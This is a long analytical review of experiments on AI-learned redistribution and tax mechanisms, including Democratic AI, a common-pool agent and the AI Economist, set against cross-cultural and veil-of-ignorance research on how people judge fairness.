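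The agent responds to the size of the pool itself, according to a simulation in which the researchers fed it false information about the pool. The correlation between pool size and equality couldn't establish this, because cooperative players may both fill the pool and get equal offers for being cooperative. When the researchers understated the pool by 90%, the agent's offers became about as unequal as the proportional rule's. When they overstated it, the offers became more equal.

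Koster and colleagues also suggest that the agent's generous offers encourage players to return coins. Their evidence is that the offers are more closely related to what players return in the same round than to what they returned before. This evidence is weaker, because players can't return more than the mechanism offers, so larger offers will tend to go with larger returns under any mechanism.

A second version of the agent, trained without memory, did almost as well. This suggests that the agent succeeded mostly by reacting to the pool and the last round, rather than by tracking individuals over many rounds.

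### A rule short enough to explain

The agent is still a network, and nobody can tell players exactly how it will treat them. The researchers therefore built a simple rule that imitates its main pattern. This interpolating rule uses the formula above but lets the weight on equal shares depend on how full the pool is:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}.$$

The researchers tried 101 values of $k$ on virtual players and chose 22, which produced the highest surplus. With such a high exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows how much the rule gives two players, one who returned nothing in the previous round and one who returned half of the group's total.

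| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who returned half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 74.9 |

Players can return only whole coins, so anyone offered less than 1 coin can't return anything that round. A player who has returned nothing is offered $w \times R/4$, which reaches 1 coin when the pool is at about 169. The rule therefore excludes free riders until the pool reaches that size, then gradually gives them another chance to return coins as it grows.

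In the sample round, the pool fell to 58.8 after players 2 and 3 returned nothing. At that size $w$ is practically zero, so only players 1 and 4 get offers. If they return everything, the pool is full again after four rounds. If they keep a fifth of each offer, refilling takes eleven rounds, and if they keep 29%, the pool never fills. Once it is full, all four players get 50 coins again, including the two who have contributed nothing since the start. A full pool also removes any gap between thrifty and greedy players, which would persist under the proportional rule.

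Exponents lower than the high one did worse in the simulations. According to Koster and colleagues, the lower exponents let excluded players back in too early, when the pool was still small and the offers were too low for them to take a real part in the game.

### More money but lower ratings

Experiment 2 compared the interpolating rule, the proportional rule and the agent, with 40 groups each. The agent was a network trained to increase earnings, and the interpolating rule was a one-line formula. Both led to higher earnings than the proportional rule, with no detectable difference between the two. Earnings were most equal under the interpolating rule.

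The researchers then used data from 990 games, including games played under the first agent and the interpolating rule, to train new virtual players and a new version of the agent. In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under the retrained agent and 80 under the interpolating rule, 640 people in all.

This time the agent did increase its groups' earnings (z = 2.35, p < 0.05), but it also made the groups less equal (z = 5.64). It increased inequality much more consistently than earnings. When groups were compared in pairs, the agent's group was more unequal about 76% of the time and earned more about 61% of the time.

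After the game, players rated their agreement with eight statements about the "manager", the game's name for the mechanism, on a five-point scale. They rated the interpolating rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and were more willing to play under it again. Koster and colleagues found this surprising, given the agent's higher surplus.

Surplus is a group total, so a mechanism that produces more of it doesn't necessarily pay most players more. Suppose one mechanism leaves four players with 1,000, 400, 400 and 200 coins, and another leaves each of them with 450. The first has the higher total, 2,000 against 1,800, but three of the four players earn more under the second. If earnings in Experiment 3 followed a similar pattern, many players could have preferred the interpolating rule because it paid them better. The paper compares group totals and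 inequality but not what a typical player earned, so the preference for the interpolating rule doesn't show that people gave up their own money for a fairer rule.

### What else differed between the two mechanisms

Players under the interpolating rule read that when the pool was large, the manager would tend to give to everyone, "no matter how much or little they reinvested", and that when it was small, more would go to those who had returned the most. Players under the agent read only that the manager aimed to make offers so that "all players make the maximum amount of money possible". Koster and colleagues deliberately made this message less informative.

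The ratings for being easy to understand are therefore almost useless as a comparison, because one group had read a summary of the rule and the other had not. The explanation could also have affected the fairness ratings. A player who gets no offer under the interpolating rule knows why, and knows that offers will resume when the pool recovers. Under the agent, the same player reads that the manager wants everyone to earn as much as possible, then gets nothing for three rounds without being told why. Players in that position might give lower ratings than if they had read no message at all.

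However, the agent's behaviour may also have deserved its lower ratings. In a supplementary analysis in the preprint, the agents sometimes cut off players who had returned a sizeable amount the round before, but the interpolating rule did not. Many people would call that unfair even after a full explanation, which might make it seem more unfair. Earnings under the agent were also less equal.

So the two mechanisms differed in what players knew, how equal earnings were, and whom they excluded. Any of these differences could have caused the higher ratings. Distrust of machines is a less likely cause, because both mechanisms appeared on screen as a manager.

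The ratings also differ from the votes in the 2022 study. Each player in Experiment 3 experienced and rated only one mechanism, so players who said they would like to play again under the interpolating rule were not choosing it over the agent. The ratings also had no consequences, unlike the 2022 votes. However, ratings can hint at why people like a mechanism, which votes cannot.

Experiment 2 could remove part of the problem, because players under the proportional rule also read a full explanation. Comparing their ratings with those for the interpolating rule would hold the level of explanation roughly constant. The researchers collected these ratings and show them in a chart, but the paper's text doesn't discuss the proportional rule's results. Even with this comparison, we still wouldn't know how players would rate the agent if it were properly explained. Finding out would require some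 groups to play under the agent after reading a description of its usual behaviour, and others to play under the interpolating rule after reading only its goal.

The explanation could have affected earnings too. Players who know that a full pool means equal shares have a reason to fill it, although they also learn that they can free-ride once it is full. But simulations with virtual players, which included no explanation, correctly predicted that the interpolating rule would match the first agent in Experiment 2, so the rule probably did not owe its high earnings to the text on the screen. There is no similar simulation for the ratings, because the virtual players predict only how many coins people return.

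### Does the agent need more time?

Players in the first three experiments had one 40-round game to get used to a mechanism, and the agent may be harder to get used to than a rule that comes with a description. Experiment 4 tested whether more experience helps. Eighty new groups played three consecutive games, half under the retrained agent and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

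Groups earned more under the agent than under the proportional rule in all three games. The agent's group earned more in about 64% of pairs in the first game and about 89% in the third. Between those two games, earnings rose under the agent and fell under the proportional rule.

The instructions may explain part of this. Players under the proportional rule read that the pool would last forever if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but also that each of them could be better off by keeping more. The first statement is useful advice, but the second may have tempted people to keep more. The second is also questionable under this rule, because keeping more than 29% shrinks a player's own next offer.

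The experiment included neither the interpolating rule nor the questionnaire, which the researchers gave only in Experiments 2 and 3, so it provides limited evidence about what people prefer. Players might have come to like the agent more by the third game as their earnings grew. They might also have grown tired of unexplained exclusions.

### The AI Economist

The best-known earlier attempt to learn redistribution without votes is Salesforce Research's *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). It trained a network to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four workers gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for money. They differ in skill, so some earn more than others for the same house. The network, called the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn at the same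 time as the planner, and each tries to maximise its after-tax income minus the effort of working.

The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity, where equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient and productivity is total income. Because the two are multiplied, an economy where everyone is equally destitute scores close to zero, and so does a rich one where a single person has almost everything. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, which improves the product by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

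A harder comparison is with the formula of the economist Emmanuel Saez, a standard result in the theory of taxation. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin earned at income $z$ as

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e(z)}.$$

$G(z)$ is how much society values an extra coin for people who earn more than $z$, relative to the average person. The lower $G(z)$ is, the higher the tax rate. The elasticity $e(z)$ measures how strongly people cut their income when taxes rise, and $\alpha(z)$ depends on how many people earn around $z$ compared with above it. If $G$ is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 2 and $e$ is 0.5, the rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If people respond twice as strongly, the rate falls to 23%.

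In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported that their planner achieved a product of equality and productivity 16% higher than the Saez formula did. The peer-reviewed version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), reports a gain of 12% with four workers, and 8% on a measure of average well-being that gives more weight to workers with low incomes. Its preprint, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports gains of 8.6% and 2% with ten workers. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner set practically the same taxes as the formula. The planner does better when workers trade, because a tax on the most skilled worker then also lowers what the others can earn by selling wood and stone, which the formula does not account for.

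Which tax system does better depends on the measure. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax on average well-being, but the federal tax often won on equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the planner's results also depend on the measure, and on the simulation including every way people might respond to a tax.

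#### The test with people

The 2020 paper also includes an experiment with paid participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Groups of four played a simplified version of the game without trading, because the researchers couldn't find a trading screen that people could use. Each group played four five-minute rounds, one each under no taxes, the federal tax, the Saez taxes and one of the planner's tax schedules, in random order. The planner's schedule came directly from the simulation, except that the researchers divided the income limits of all the tax brackets by three because people earned less than simulated workers.

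On equality times productivity, the planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez taxes, and the only alternative they significantly beat was no taxes. The 16% advantage from the simulation didn't carry over. On welfare weighted towards the poorer players, the planner's taxes did significantly better than all three alternatives. The two results come from separate batches of 58 and 57 participants. Across both batches, the researchers dropped the 14 of 125 rounds in which the group produced less than 1,000 coins, to exclude connection failures and inactive players. But productivity is one of the two factors in the first measure, so this could also have removed the worst rounds of a tax that badly discouraged work.

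Nobody asked the participants which tax they liked best, which was a missed opportunity because many of them had just worked under all four systems. An exit survey covered their strategy, why they thought they had won or lost, and what had confused them. The 2021 preprint leaves out the human experiment and describes all its results as coming from simulation.

Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept the planner's tax rates, which exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for some lower incomes. But the rate alone doesn't show who gains, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Suppose four people earn 100, 20, 10 and 10 coins and pay 60% each. The revenue is 84 coins, so each gets 21 back, and a person who earned 10 ends up with 25. People might support such a tax after living under it, even if they would have rejected it after seeing only the rate. As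 with the common-pool agent, their preference could depend on what they know about the mechanism when they judge it.

### Earnings or approval as the training goal

Training for earnings is easier because it doesn't require a model of how people vote. Newer work on taxes has mostly kept to goals that a computer can calculate directly. The 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues still uses equality times productivity as its overall score. *TaxAgent* (2025) replaces workers that follow fixed rules with language models meant to respond to taxes more like people do. That may improve predictions of how people behave, but it doesn't measure whether they approve of the result.

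Earnings alone don't measure how the money is divided, and the common-pool experiments suggest that players may care about the division, or at least about their own share. One remedy is to add equality to the agent's goal, which Koster and colleagues did in a simulation in the preprint by retraining the agent with a penalty for inequality in earnings. As they increased the penalty, both inequality and the surplus fell. Each penalty weight produces a different compromise between the two, and neither the simulation nor the formula for surplus determines which is best.

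Groups could choose among these compromises by playing under agents trained with different penalties, then voting for the one they want to use in further paid rounds. All the agents would be explained in equal detail.

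## Do the votes show a sense of fairness or self-interest?

Players in the 2022 study seem to have voted mostly out of self-interest, although a sense of fairness may have played a part. When they voted, they knew their endowments and had already played for money under both mechanisms. A player who chose HCRM may have thought it was fair, earned more under it, or both. Other experiments separate these motives by asking people to divide rewards they won't receive, or to choose a rule before they know how it will affect them. Their results suggest that people care about fairness but disagree about what is fair, although none of these experiments tested HCRM.

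### Votes that fit both motives

Suppose a group has endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and everyone contributes all their coins. The libertarian rule pays the head player 16 coins and each tail player 6.4. The liberal egalitarian rule pays all four players 8.8. A tail player who votes for the liberal egalitarian rule may believe that a random draw shouldn't decide how much people get, or may just want the extra 2.4 coins a round. A head player's vote for the same rule is better evidence of a sense of fairness, because that player gives up 7.2 coins a round. But three of the four voters are tail players, so most votes in this example are consistent with either motive.

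Comparing the votes of head and tail players would help separate fairness from self-interest. Chance decided who became the head player, so on average the two groups should have started with the same ideas about fairness, and any systematic difference in their votes must come from their position. That difference could reflect greed, but people who receive more may also sincerely come to believe they deserve it.

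The human data that Koster and colleagues released would allow this comparison. The data could also show how many players voted for HCRM after it had paid them almost nothing for giving little. Self-interest can't easily explain a vote for a penalty that had cost the player money, unless the player planned to give more in the bonus rounds.

### What predicted the votes

The best predictor of a player's vote was how much each mechanism had paid that player, which suggests self-interest. Koster and colleagues found that models that included the Gini coefficient or the other players' payouts fitted the votes less well. If voters had cared much about how the money was divided, this information should have helped. But the Gini coefficient measures only overall inequality, and a voter who thinks people who give more should get more wouldn't want to minimize it. The result is therefore evidence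 against a preference for equality, but not against a sense of fairness in general.

Relative payout was the most consistent predictor, so the researchers conclude that players took their endowment into account when judging how generous a mechanism had been. This need not be a fairness judgement, because a player's endowment never changed, and whichever mechanism paid a player more coins therefore also paid more relative to the endowment. Dividing by the endowment affects only how strongly we would expect a player to react to an extra coin.

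Players in poorer groups also had a financial reason to react more strongly, because each of their coins was worth more real money. The researchers set higher exchange rates for groups with smaller total endowments to keep the stakes similar. If the rate was exactly inversely proportional to the total, a coin was worth 2.5 times as much in a group with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 as in one where all four players had 10.

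The questionnaire also suggests that players voted out of self-interest. Players answered seven questions after voting, and their answers to "Which referee will lead to you individually doing better?" were by far the strongest predictor of their votes (t ≈ 26). Answers about fairness, transparency, collaboration, everyone doing better, and the majority doing better also predicted votes (all t above 4), but answers about leniency did not. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested.

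That is a reasonable summary, although having just voted may have influenced the players' answers. It is also unclear whether the researchers tested all the answers in a single model. If they did, the fairness answer predicted votes even among players who gave the same answer about their own earnings. If they tested each answer separately, the fairness answer might have predicted votes only because players considered the better-paying mechanism fairer.

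A more direct sign of fairness would be support for HCRM that payouts don't explain. The researchers' statistical model estimates how much voters favoured HCRM when both mechanisms paid them the same and their groups contributed the same. A t statistic above about 2 would be unlikely if voters had no such preference.

| HCRM's rival | Votes for HCRM | Leftover preference for HCRM (t) |
|---|---|---|
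| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.1% | −0.5 |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% | 5.57 |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 53.8% | 3.21 |
| Rational mechanism | 57.2% | 1.81 |

The strict egalitarian rule pays free riders as much as everyone else, so voters who wanted to punish free riders on principle should have favoured HCRM even at equal payouts. Surprisingly, there is no sign of this in the model, although HCRM won by its widest margin against the egalitarian rule. Players seem to have preferred HCRM to an equal split mainly because it paid them more.

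Fairness may explain the leftover support for the learned rule over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. Another possible reason is that the model omitted part of players' earnings, because it included what they received from the fund but not the coins they kept. Koster and colleagues explained some of the remaining variation with the questionnaire answers, but those answers cover both fairness and personal gain.

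Players also lost little by voting on principle, because a single vote barely affected their earnings. In the example above, a head player who votes for the liberal egalitarian rule gives up 7.2 coins on average, roughly 2% of what a head player earns in the whole session. Even a weak sense of fairness could outweigh such a small loss, so people who voted for fairness in this game might not do so with more at stake.

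### Why the rational mechanism lost

The rational mechanism favoured the poorer "tail" players in unequal groups, so its defeat might look as if they refused to exploit the richer player. Koster and colleagues conclude that people don't prefer a policy aimed only at benefiting the less well-off majority.

However, tail players also had a selfish reason to reject the rational mechanism, because the head player soon stopped contributing. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and a mechanism gives the whole fund to the tail players. The head player keeps all 10 coins, the tail players give all 12 of theirs, and each gets 6.4 back. If the mechanism instead pays the head player just over 10 coins for giving everything, each tail player gets almost 8.4, so tail players who care only about money would vote to pay the head player.

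The statistical model is consistent with this explanation. Relative payout predicted how people voted between HCRM and the rational mechanism (t = 3.41), and the preference for HCRM that remained after accounting for relative payout was too small to distinguish from chance.

To test whether tail players object to exploiting the head player, researchers would need a mechanism that exploits the head player but still pays the tail players more than the alternative does. They could arrange this by topping up the fund to the same level under both mechanisms. If tail players then voted against that mechanism, self-interest couldn't explain their votes, because they would be giving up money.

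### Dividing rewards among other people

The choices of impartial spectators are better evidence of what people think is fair than the choices of players, because Cappelen and colleagues had to use statistics to separate their players' sense of fairness from self-interest, and researchers who study spectators don't.

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional characters who play a video game together. A table showed how much gold each character could earn alone and how much each pair could earn. The participants' own pay didn't depend on how they divided the gold. After removing people who had answered too quickly or given nonsensical answers, the researchers had 75 participants who each divided the gold in 11 games, and another 74 who did so in 17 games.

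The researchers compared these divisions with the Shapley value, a standard solution in cooperative game theory. A character's Shapley value is the amount by which the team's earnings rise when he or she joins, averaged over all the orders in which the characters could join one at a time. In one game, the characters could earn 30, 20 and 10 pieces alone, and each pair could earn the sum of its members' amounts. The order makes no difference here, so the Shapley values are 30, 20 and 10.

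We can do the same calculation for the public investment game. If a subgroup's output is 1.6 times what its members contribute, a player who joins always adds 1.6 times their own contribution. The Shapley value is then $1.6\,c_i$, the payout under the libertarian rule. Dividing the reward equally corresponds to the strict egalitarian rule.

A third of the participants in the first experiment and about a quarter of those in the second split the gold equally in every game. Many others gave more to characters who could earn more alone, and these solo earnings mattered more than the Shapley value implies. For example, two games had the same Shapley values of 30, 15 and 15. Fourteen people chose a division close to 40, 10 and 10 when the characters could earn those amounts alone, but 3 did when the characters could earn 15, 0 and 0 alone.

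Participants also rarely left anyone with nothing. In four games, one character added nothing to any team and therefore had a Shapley value of zero, yet only 11% of the divisions gave that character no gold. By contrast, HCRM pays very little to a player who gives little when the others give a lot, which impartial judges might find too harsh. The comparison is imperfect because the player chose to give little, while the character had nothing to add.

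d'Eon and Larson acknowledge that the use of crowd workers, who often hurry, might explain the many equal splits. The story may have mattered as well, since one participant remarked that people who play such video games usually share their loot evenly. The gold was also imaginary, so nobody gained or lost by these decisions.

d'Eon and Larson also describe an earlier experiment by de Clippel and Rozen with real recipients. Three people earned baskets of items by answering trivia questions, and impartial decision makers then divided money among them according to what the baskets were worth. Most chose a compromise between an equal split and the Shapley value. In the public investment game, this would be a compromise between the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules.

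Neither experiment gave the recipients different endowments, so neither can show whether spectators would prefer to reward the number of coins contributed or the contribution relative to endowment. But both suggest that people without a personal stake still disagree about fairness. Even if every player in the 2022 study had voted for the mechanism they considered fairer, HCRM might have won only 54% or 66% of the votes, so a divided vote is not a sign of self-interest.

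### Choosing before knowing who gains

People can also choose a rule before they know how it will affect them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own position in it.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, and some players' fields had more trees than others. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they would get, and the rest chose afterwards. The other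 three players were computer programs, but the researchers told participants this only in the fourth study.

In four of the five studies, people who chose behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off than people who knew their position. In the two largest, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. A factor of 2.6 would, for example, raise the share of people who help the worst-off from 50% to 72%. Players in the 2022 study knew their position when they voted, so these results give good reason to think that self-interest influenced them.

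However, people behind the veil may still choose out of self-interest. If they fear getting the worst field, they may help the worst-off as insurance. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness was the stronger motive. They asked participants to explain their choices and recorded who mentioned fairness or equality. In the first study, these mentions explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%.

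That comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. Participants explained their choices only after making them, and it is hard to justify helping the worst-off without mentioning fairness or equality. A general questionnaire about risk may also be a poor measure of how much someone worries about getting a bad field.

In the fourth study, the veil made participants more likely to help the worst-off even when they knew that the other players were programs. Concern for other people can't explain this, because no other people were involved. Participants may have wanted insurance against being the worst-off themselves, or may have applied a familiar rule of fairness out of habit. But Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves,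 a difference that caution alone can't explain.

The researchers also asked participants to choose again for an imaginary second round in which they knew their position. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more by switching to the other principle. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil may have a lasting effect on what people support, although the round was imaginary and keeping the choice did not reduce anyone's actual earnings.

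In the fifth study, participants saw no descriptions of the principles, only the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and bar charts of the results. The veil had no clear effect on their choices (P = 0.21), though with 196 participants in the analysis, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result is relevant to the 2022 votes because those players also knew the mechanisms only as referees A and B. If people need a description to think about fairness, a veil might not have changed those votes much.

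Neither of the assistant's principles rewarded effort or penalised free riding, so these studies can't show how people behind a veil would judge HCRM.

### An experiment that could separate the motives

To find out why people vote for HCRM, researchers could have three kinds of judges choose between the same two mechanisms.

| Who votes | What they stand to gain | What could influence their votes |
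|---|---|---|
| Players who know their role | Earnings in that role | Fairness and self-interest |
| Players whose roles are still undecided | Earnings in an unknown role | Fairness, average earnings and caution |
| Spectators | Nothing | Fairness |

Weidinger and colleagues report that Aguiar, Becker and Miller have already compared veiled stakeholders with involved spectators and detached observers. The new experiment would apply a similar comparison to HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule.

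All the judges would need the same experience of the mechanisms. Players in the 2022 study always had the same role, so they probably had it in mind when they voted. In the new experiment, everyone would first play short games under both mechanisms and take a turn as head player under each. One group of players would then learn their roles for the final paid rounds and vote. Another group would vote before the computer drew the roles. The spectators would vote on the mechanism for other people's paid rounds and receive a fixed fee.

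Endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins would work well, because the two mechanisms should then affect head and tail players differently. Self-interest is the likely cause if players who know their role vote for the mechanism that pays that role better, while future head and tail players vote alike before roles are decided. If spectators also favour HCRM, personal gain alone can't explain its popularity.

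Players who vote before the draw might favour a mechanism because it pays more on average or protects them from a bad result. To measure this, researchers could repeat the vote with programs in place of the other three players, as in the fourth veil study. They could also describe the mechanisms to half the judges, to see whether this makes people think more about fairness.

If the votes are independent, about 375 per group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference between vote shares of 54% and 64%. To detect a majority as small as HCRM's 53.8% against the liberal egalitarian rule, they would need about 1,350 votes from spectators alone. Players in the same group tend to vote alike, so the researchers would need more votes from them.

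The researchers could also offer some players a small bonus of random size if a particular mechanism wins, to measure how much money it takes to change a vote. If players who know their role switch for a few coins, while spectators clearly prefer one mechanism, then people have a view about fairness but won't give up much money to act on it.

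## Whose preferences are used, and how are they combined?

The 2022 Democratic AI study used the preferences of online workers in the UK and the USA and combined them by counting votes. The researchers recorded no personal information about these workers, so nobody can check how well they represent either country. Experiments in 60 countries show that people disagree widely about whether inequality caused by luck is fair, so a mechanism trained elsewhere could redistribute differently. Counting votes is only one way to combine preferences, and it can select a rule that leaves the group as a whole with less than another rule would.

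### Who voted

Koster and colleagues recruited players over about eight months from two crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do short tasks for pay. They used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part twice, but they collected no identifiers, so they couldn't be completely sure that no one did.

Keeping no personal records protected the players' privacy, but it also means the released data can't show whether votes varied with age, income, politics or even country. Comparing the votes of rich and poor players in the game doesn't fill this gap, because their wealth was assigned at random and lasted only half an hour.

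Such gaps matter most when a vote is close. Suppose 70% of the players were under 40, compared with half of the country's adults. If 60% of the younger players and 45% of the older ones voted for HCRM, it would win 55.5% of the votes, but only 52.5% after adjusting for age. HCRM's published share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 54.5%, which is 4.5 points above a tie, so a 3-point drop would remove two thirds of its margin. Even a researcher who knew every player's age could make this correction only roughly, because each player's experience also depended on the other three people in the group.

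Training merged people's preferences before anyone counted a vote. A single network learned to imitate all the players, and it had few examples of unusual players to learn from. The voting formula assumed that people react to their relative payouts in the same way, whether they want equality or want to keep what they earn.

### Fairness views in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment on how such views differ, with more than 65,000 participants. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* dates the survey to 2018, and AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* dates the journal article to September 2026.

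Each participant was an impartial spectator who divided money between two real workers. One worker had a $6 bonus and the other had nothing. Spectators could leave the money as it was, move some of it (leaving $4.50 and $1.50), or split it equally. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the bonus, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery had also decided, but redistribution wasted money, so an equal split left each worker with $2 instead of $3.

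Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the average Gini coefficients of these divisions, where 1 means that one worker kept everything. The average was 0.366 when luck caused the inequality, 0.678 when productivity did, and 0.417 when luck did and redistribution was costly. Changing the source of inequality from luck to productivity therefore raised the average about six times as much as making redistribution costly.

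Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers can estimate how common a view is in a country but can't classify individuals. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, explains the method. The share of egalitarians is the share of spectators who split the money equally even when productivity decided who earned it. The share of libertarians is the share who accept inequality even when luck decided. The rest are meritocrats, who accept inequality that reflects performance but not luck. If 20% of a country's spectators split the money equally in the productivity version and 30% accept inequality in the luck version, the estimated share of meritocrats is 50%.

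Meritocrats were most common in the Western world. Their share is higher in countries with a higher national income per head (a correlation of 0.62) and, according to the review, quite small in China, India and many low- and middle-income countries. Science Norway reports that spectators in Norway chose the least inequality and those in China the most. The libertarian view was most common in China and India, where, according to AlphaGalileo, most people opposed redistributing gains from luck.

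The contrast between Norway and China also appears when the recipients are children. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* describes an experiment in which two children completed the same task but only one received money. In Norway, 62% of adults made the children's rewards equal, compared with 19% in Shanghai. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the adults' income and education and whether they were parents.

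Preferences also differ among rich Western countries. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The two countries have similar shares of meritocrats, but the USA has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. People in the UK and the USA may also differ, but the Democratic AI study can't show whether its players from the two countries did.

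### Differences within a country

Preferences also differ within countries. The 2022 review describes an experiment in which a representative sample of 15-year-olds in Norway decided how to divide the earnings of two other participants, one of whom had earned three times as much by being more productive. Teenagers from families in the bottom fifth for both income and education were significantly more likely to split the money equally.

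The same teenagers also divided money between themselves and another participant, and family background made no difference to how much they kept. Background seems to have influenced what they considered fair, but not how selfish they were. If this holds for adults, recruiting more people from poor families would change the votes cast on principle, but not those cast for personal gain.

Views of fairness also vary with age and experience. In another Norwegian study in the review, most fifth-graders were egalitarians, but from seventh grade on, most children were meritocrats. In a laboratory experiment by Cassar and Klein, people who had just lost a tournament gave significantly more to others who lost in similar situations. Being assigned the role of a tail player in the public investment game could likewise change what a person considers fair, so the votes may partly reflect views that the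 game produced.

Other global surveys point to more differences that a sample could miss:

- Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about whether their altruism depends on their relationship to the recipient. The answers varied with age and religiosity.
- Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis*, found that people in many countries are sharply divided over whether the rich became rich by being selfish. Where people believe this, they consider inequality less fair and support redistribution more.
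- *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* reports that people with higher incomes were more inclined to return favours in 69 of 76 countries.

The last finding could affect contributions as well as votes, because people who return favours may keep giving for longer when others give.

### What a mechanism trained on one population might get wrong

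The fairness views in these surveys correspond closely to the three familiar redistribution rules. Suppose two people, $i$ and $j$, earn $X$ together. Person $i$ produces $a_i$ units and gets a price $p_i$ for each, which is outside his or her control. In Almås and colleagues' 2022 review, the fair income for person $i$ according to egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians is

$$m^E = \frac{X}{2}, \qquad m^M = \frac{a_i}{a_i + a_j}\,X, \qquad m^L = \frac{a_i p_i}{a_i p_i + a_j p_j}\,X.$$

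If $a$ is a player's relative contribution and $p$ is the endowment, then $a \times p$ is the number of coins the player gives. With $X$ as the fund, the three formulas become the strict egalitarian, liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules for two players. The correspondence is imperfect because in the surveys $a$ stands for how much a person produced, while in the game it stands for how much a person chose to give.

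The winning rule could depend on who votes. As an invented example, suppose people vote purely on principle between the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules, and egalitarians choose the first because it is more equal. The liberal egalitarian rule would win with 70% of the votes in a country with 30% libertarians, but lose with 45% in a country with 55% libertarians. HCRM is broadly liberal egalitarian, so it might also be less popular where more people accept inequality caused by luck.

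However, the players in the 2022 study seem to have voted mostly out of self-interest. Wherever they live, three of the four players in an unequal group gain from a rule that corrects for endowments. Cultural differences would then affect the votes less than this example suggests.

Differences between societies could still affect what people contribute. The 2022 review describes a study of 15 small-scale societies by Henrich and colleagues, in which people shared more or less depending on how integrated their society was into markets and how much it gained from cooperation. A head player in one country might tolerate a low payout that would make a head player elsewhere stop giving. HCRM learned how low a payout head players would tolerate by training with virtual players based on the pilot games. Adapting it to another country would therefore require new games there, as well as new votes.

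### Three votes to one

Even a perfectly representative group has to combine its members' preferences somehow. Consider two invented rules and the coins that four players earn under each:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Players 2, 3 and 4 | 5 each | 4.5 each |
| Votes, if everyone votes for the higher earnings | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 26.5 |
| Lowest earnings | 4 | 4.5 |
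| Product of the four earnings | 500 | about 1,185 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Rule A wins the election, although B has the higher total, the higher minimum and the higher product.

Choosing the rule with the highest total protects the group's wealth but ignores who gets it. A rule that paid one player 27 coins and the others nothing would rank above both A and B.

Choosing the highest minimum protects whichever player is worst off. Only the lowest earnings count, so raising them from 4.5 to 4.6 coins would justify almost any loss to the richer players.

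The product of the players' earnings is zero if any player gets nothing, so maximizing it protects everyone from being left with nothing. It is a compromise because it also rises when the group gets richer. Doubling one player's earnings doubles the product, whether that player is rich or poor.

Majority voting gives each person an equal say and doesn't require anyone to measure how much people gain, which is useful when the gains aren't in money. But because it ignores the size of gains and losses, A wins even though three players gain only half a coin each and player 1 loses 9. That result isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who value equality might choose A on principle.

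The result also depends on which rules people can vote on. A third rule, C, could start from B's payouts and move 1 coin from player 1 to each of the others. C pays 10, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.5. Everyone earns more than under A, so C would beat A unanimously. Voters choosing between A and B can't pick C, but a network that searches many possible rules might find it.

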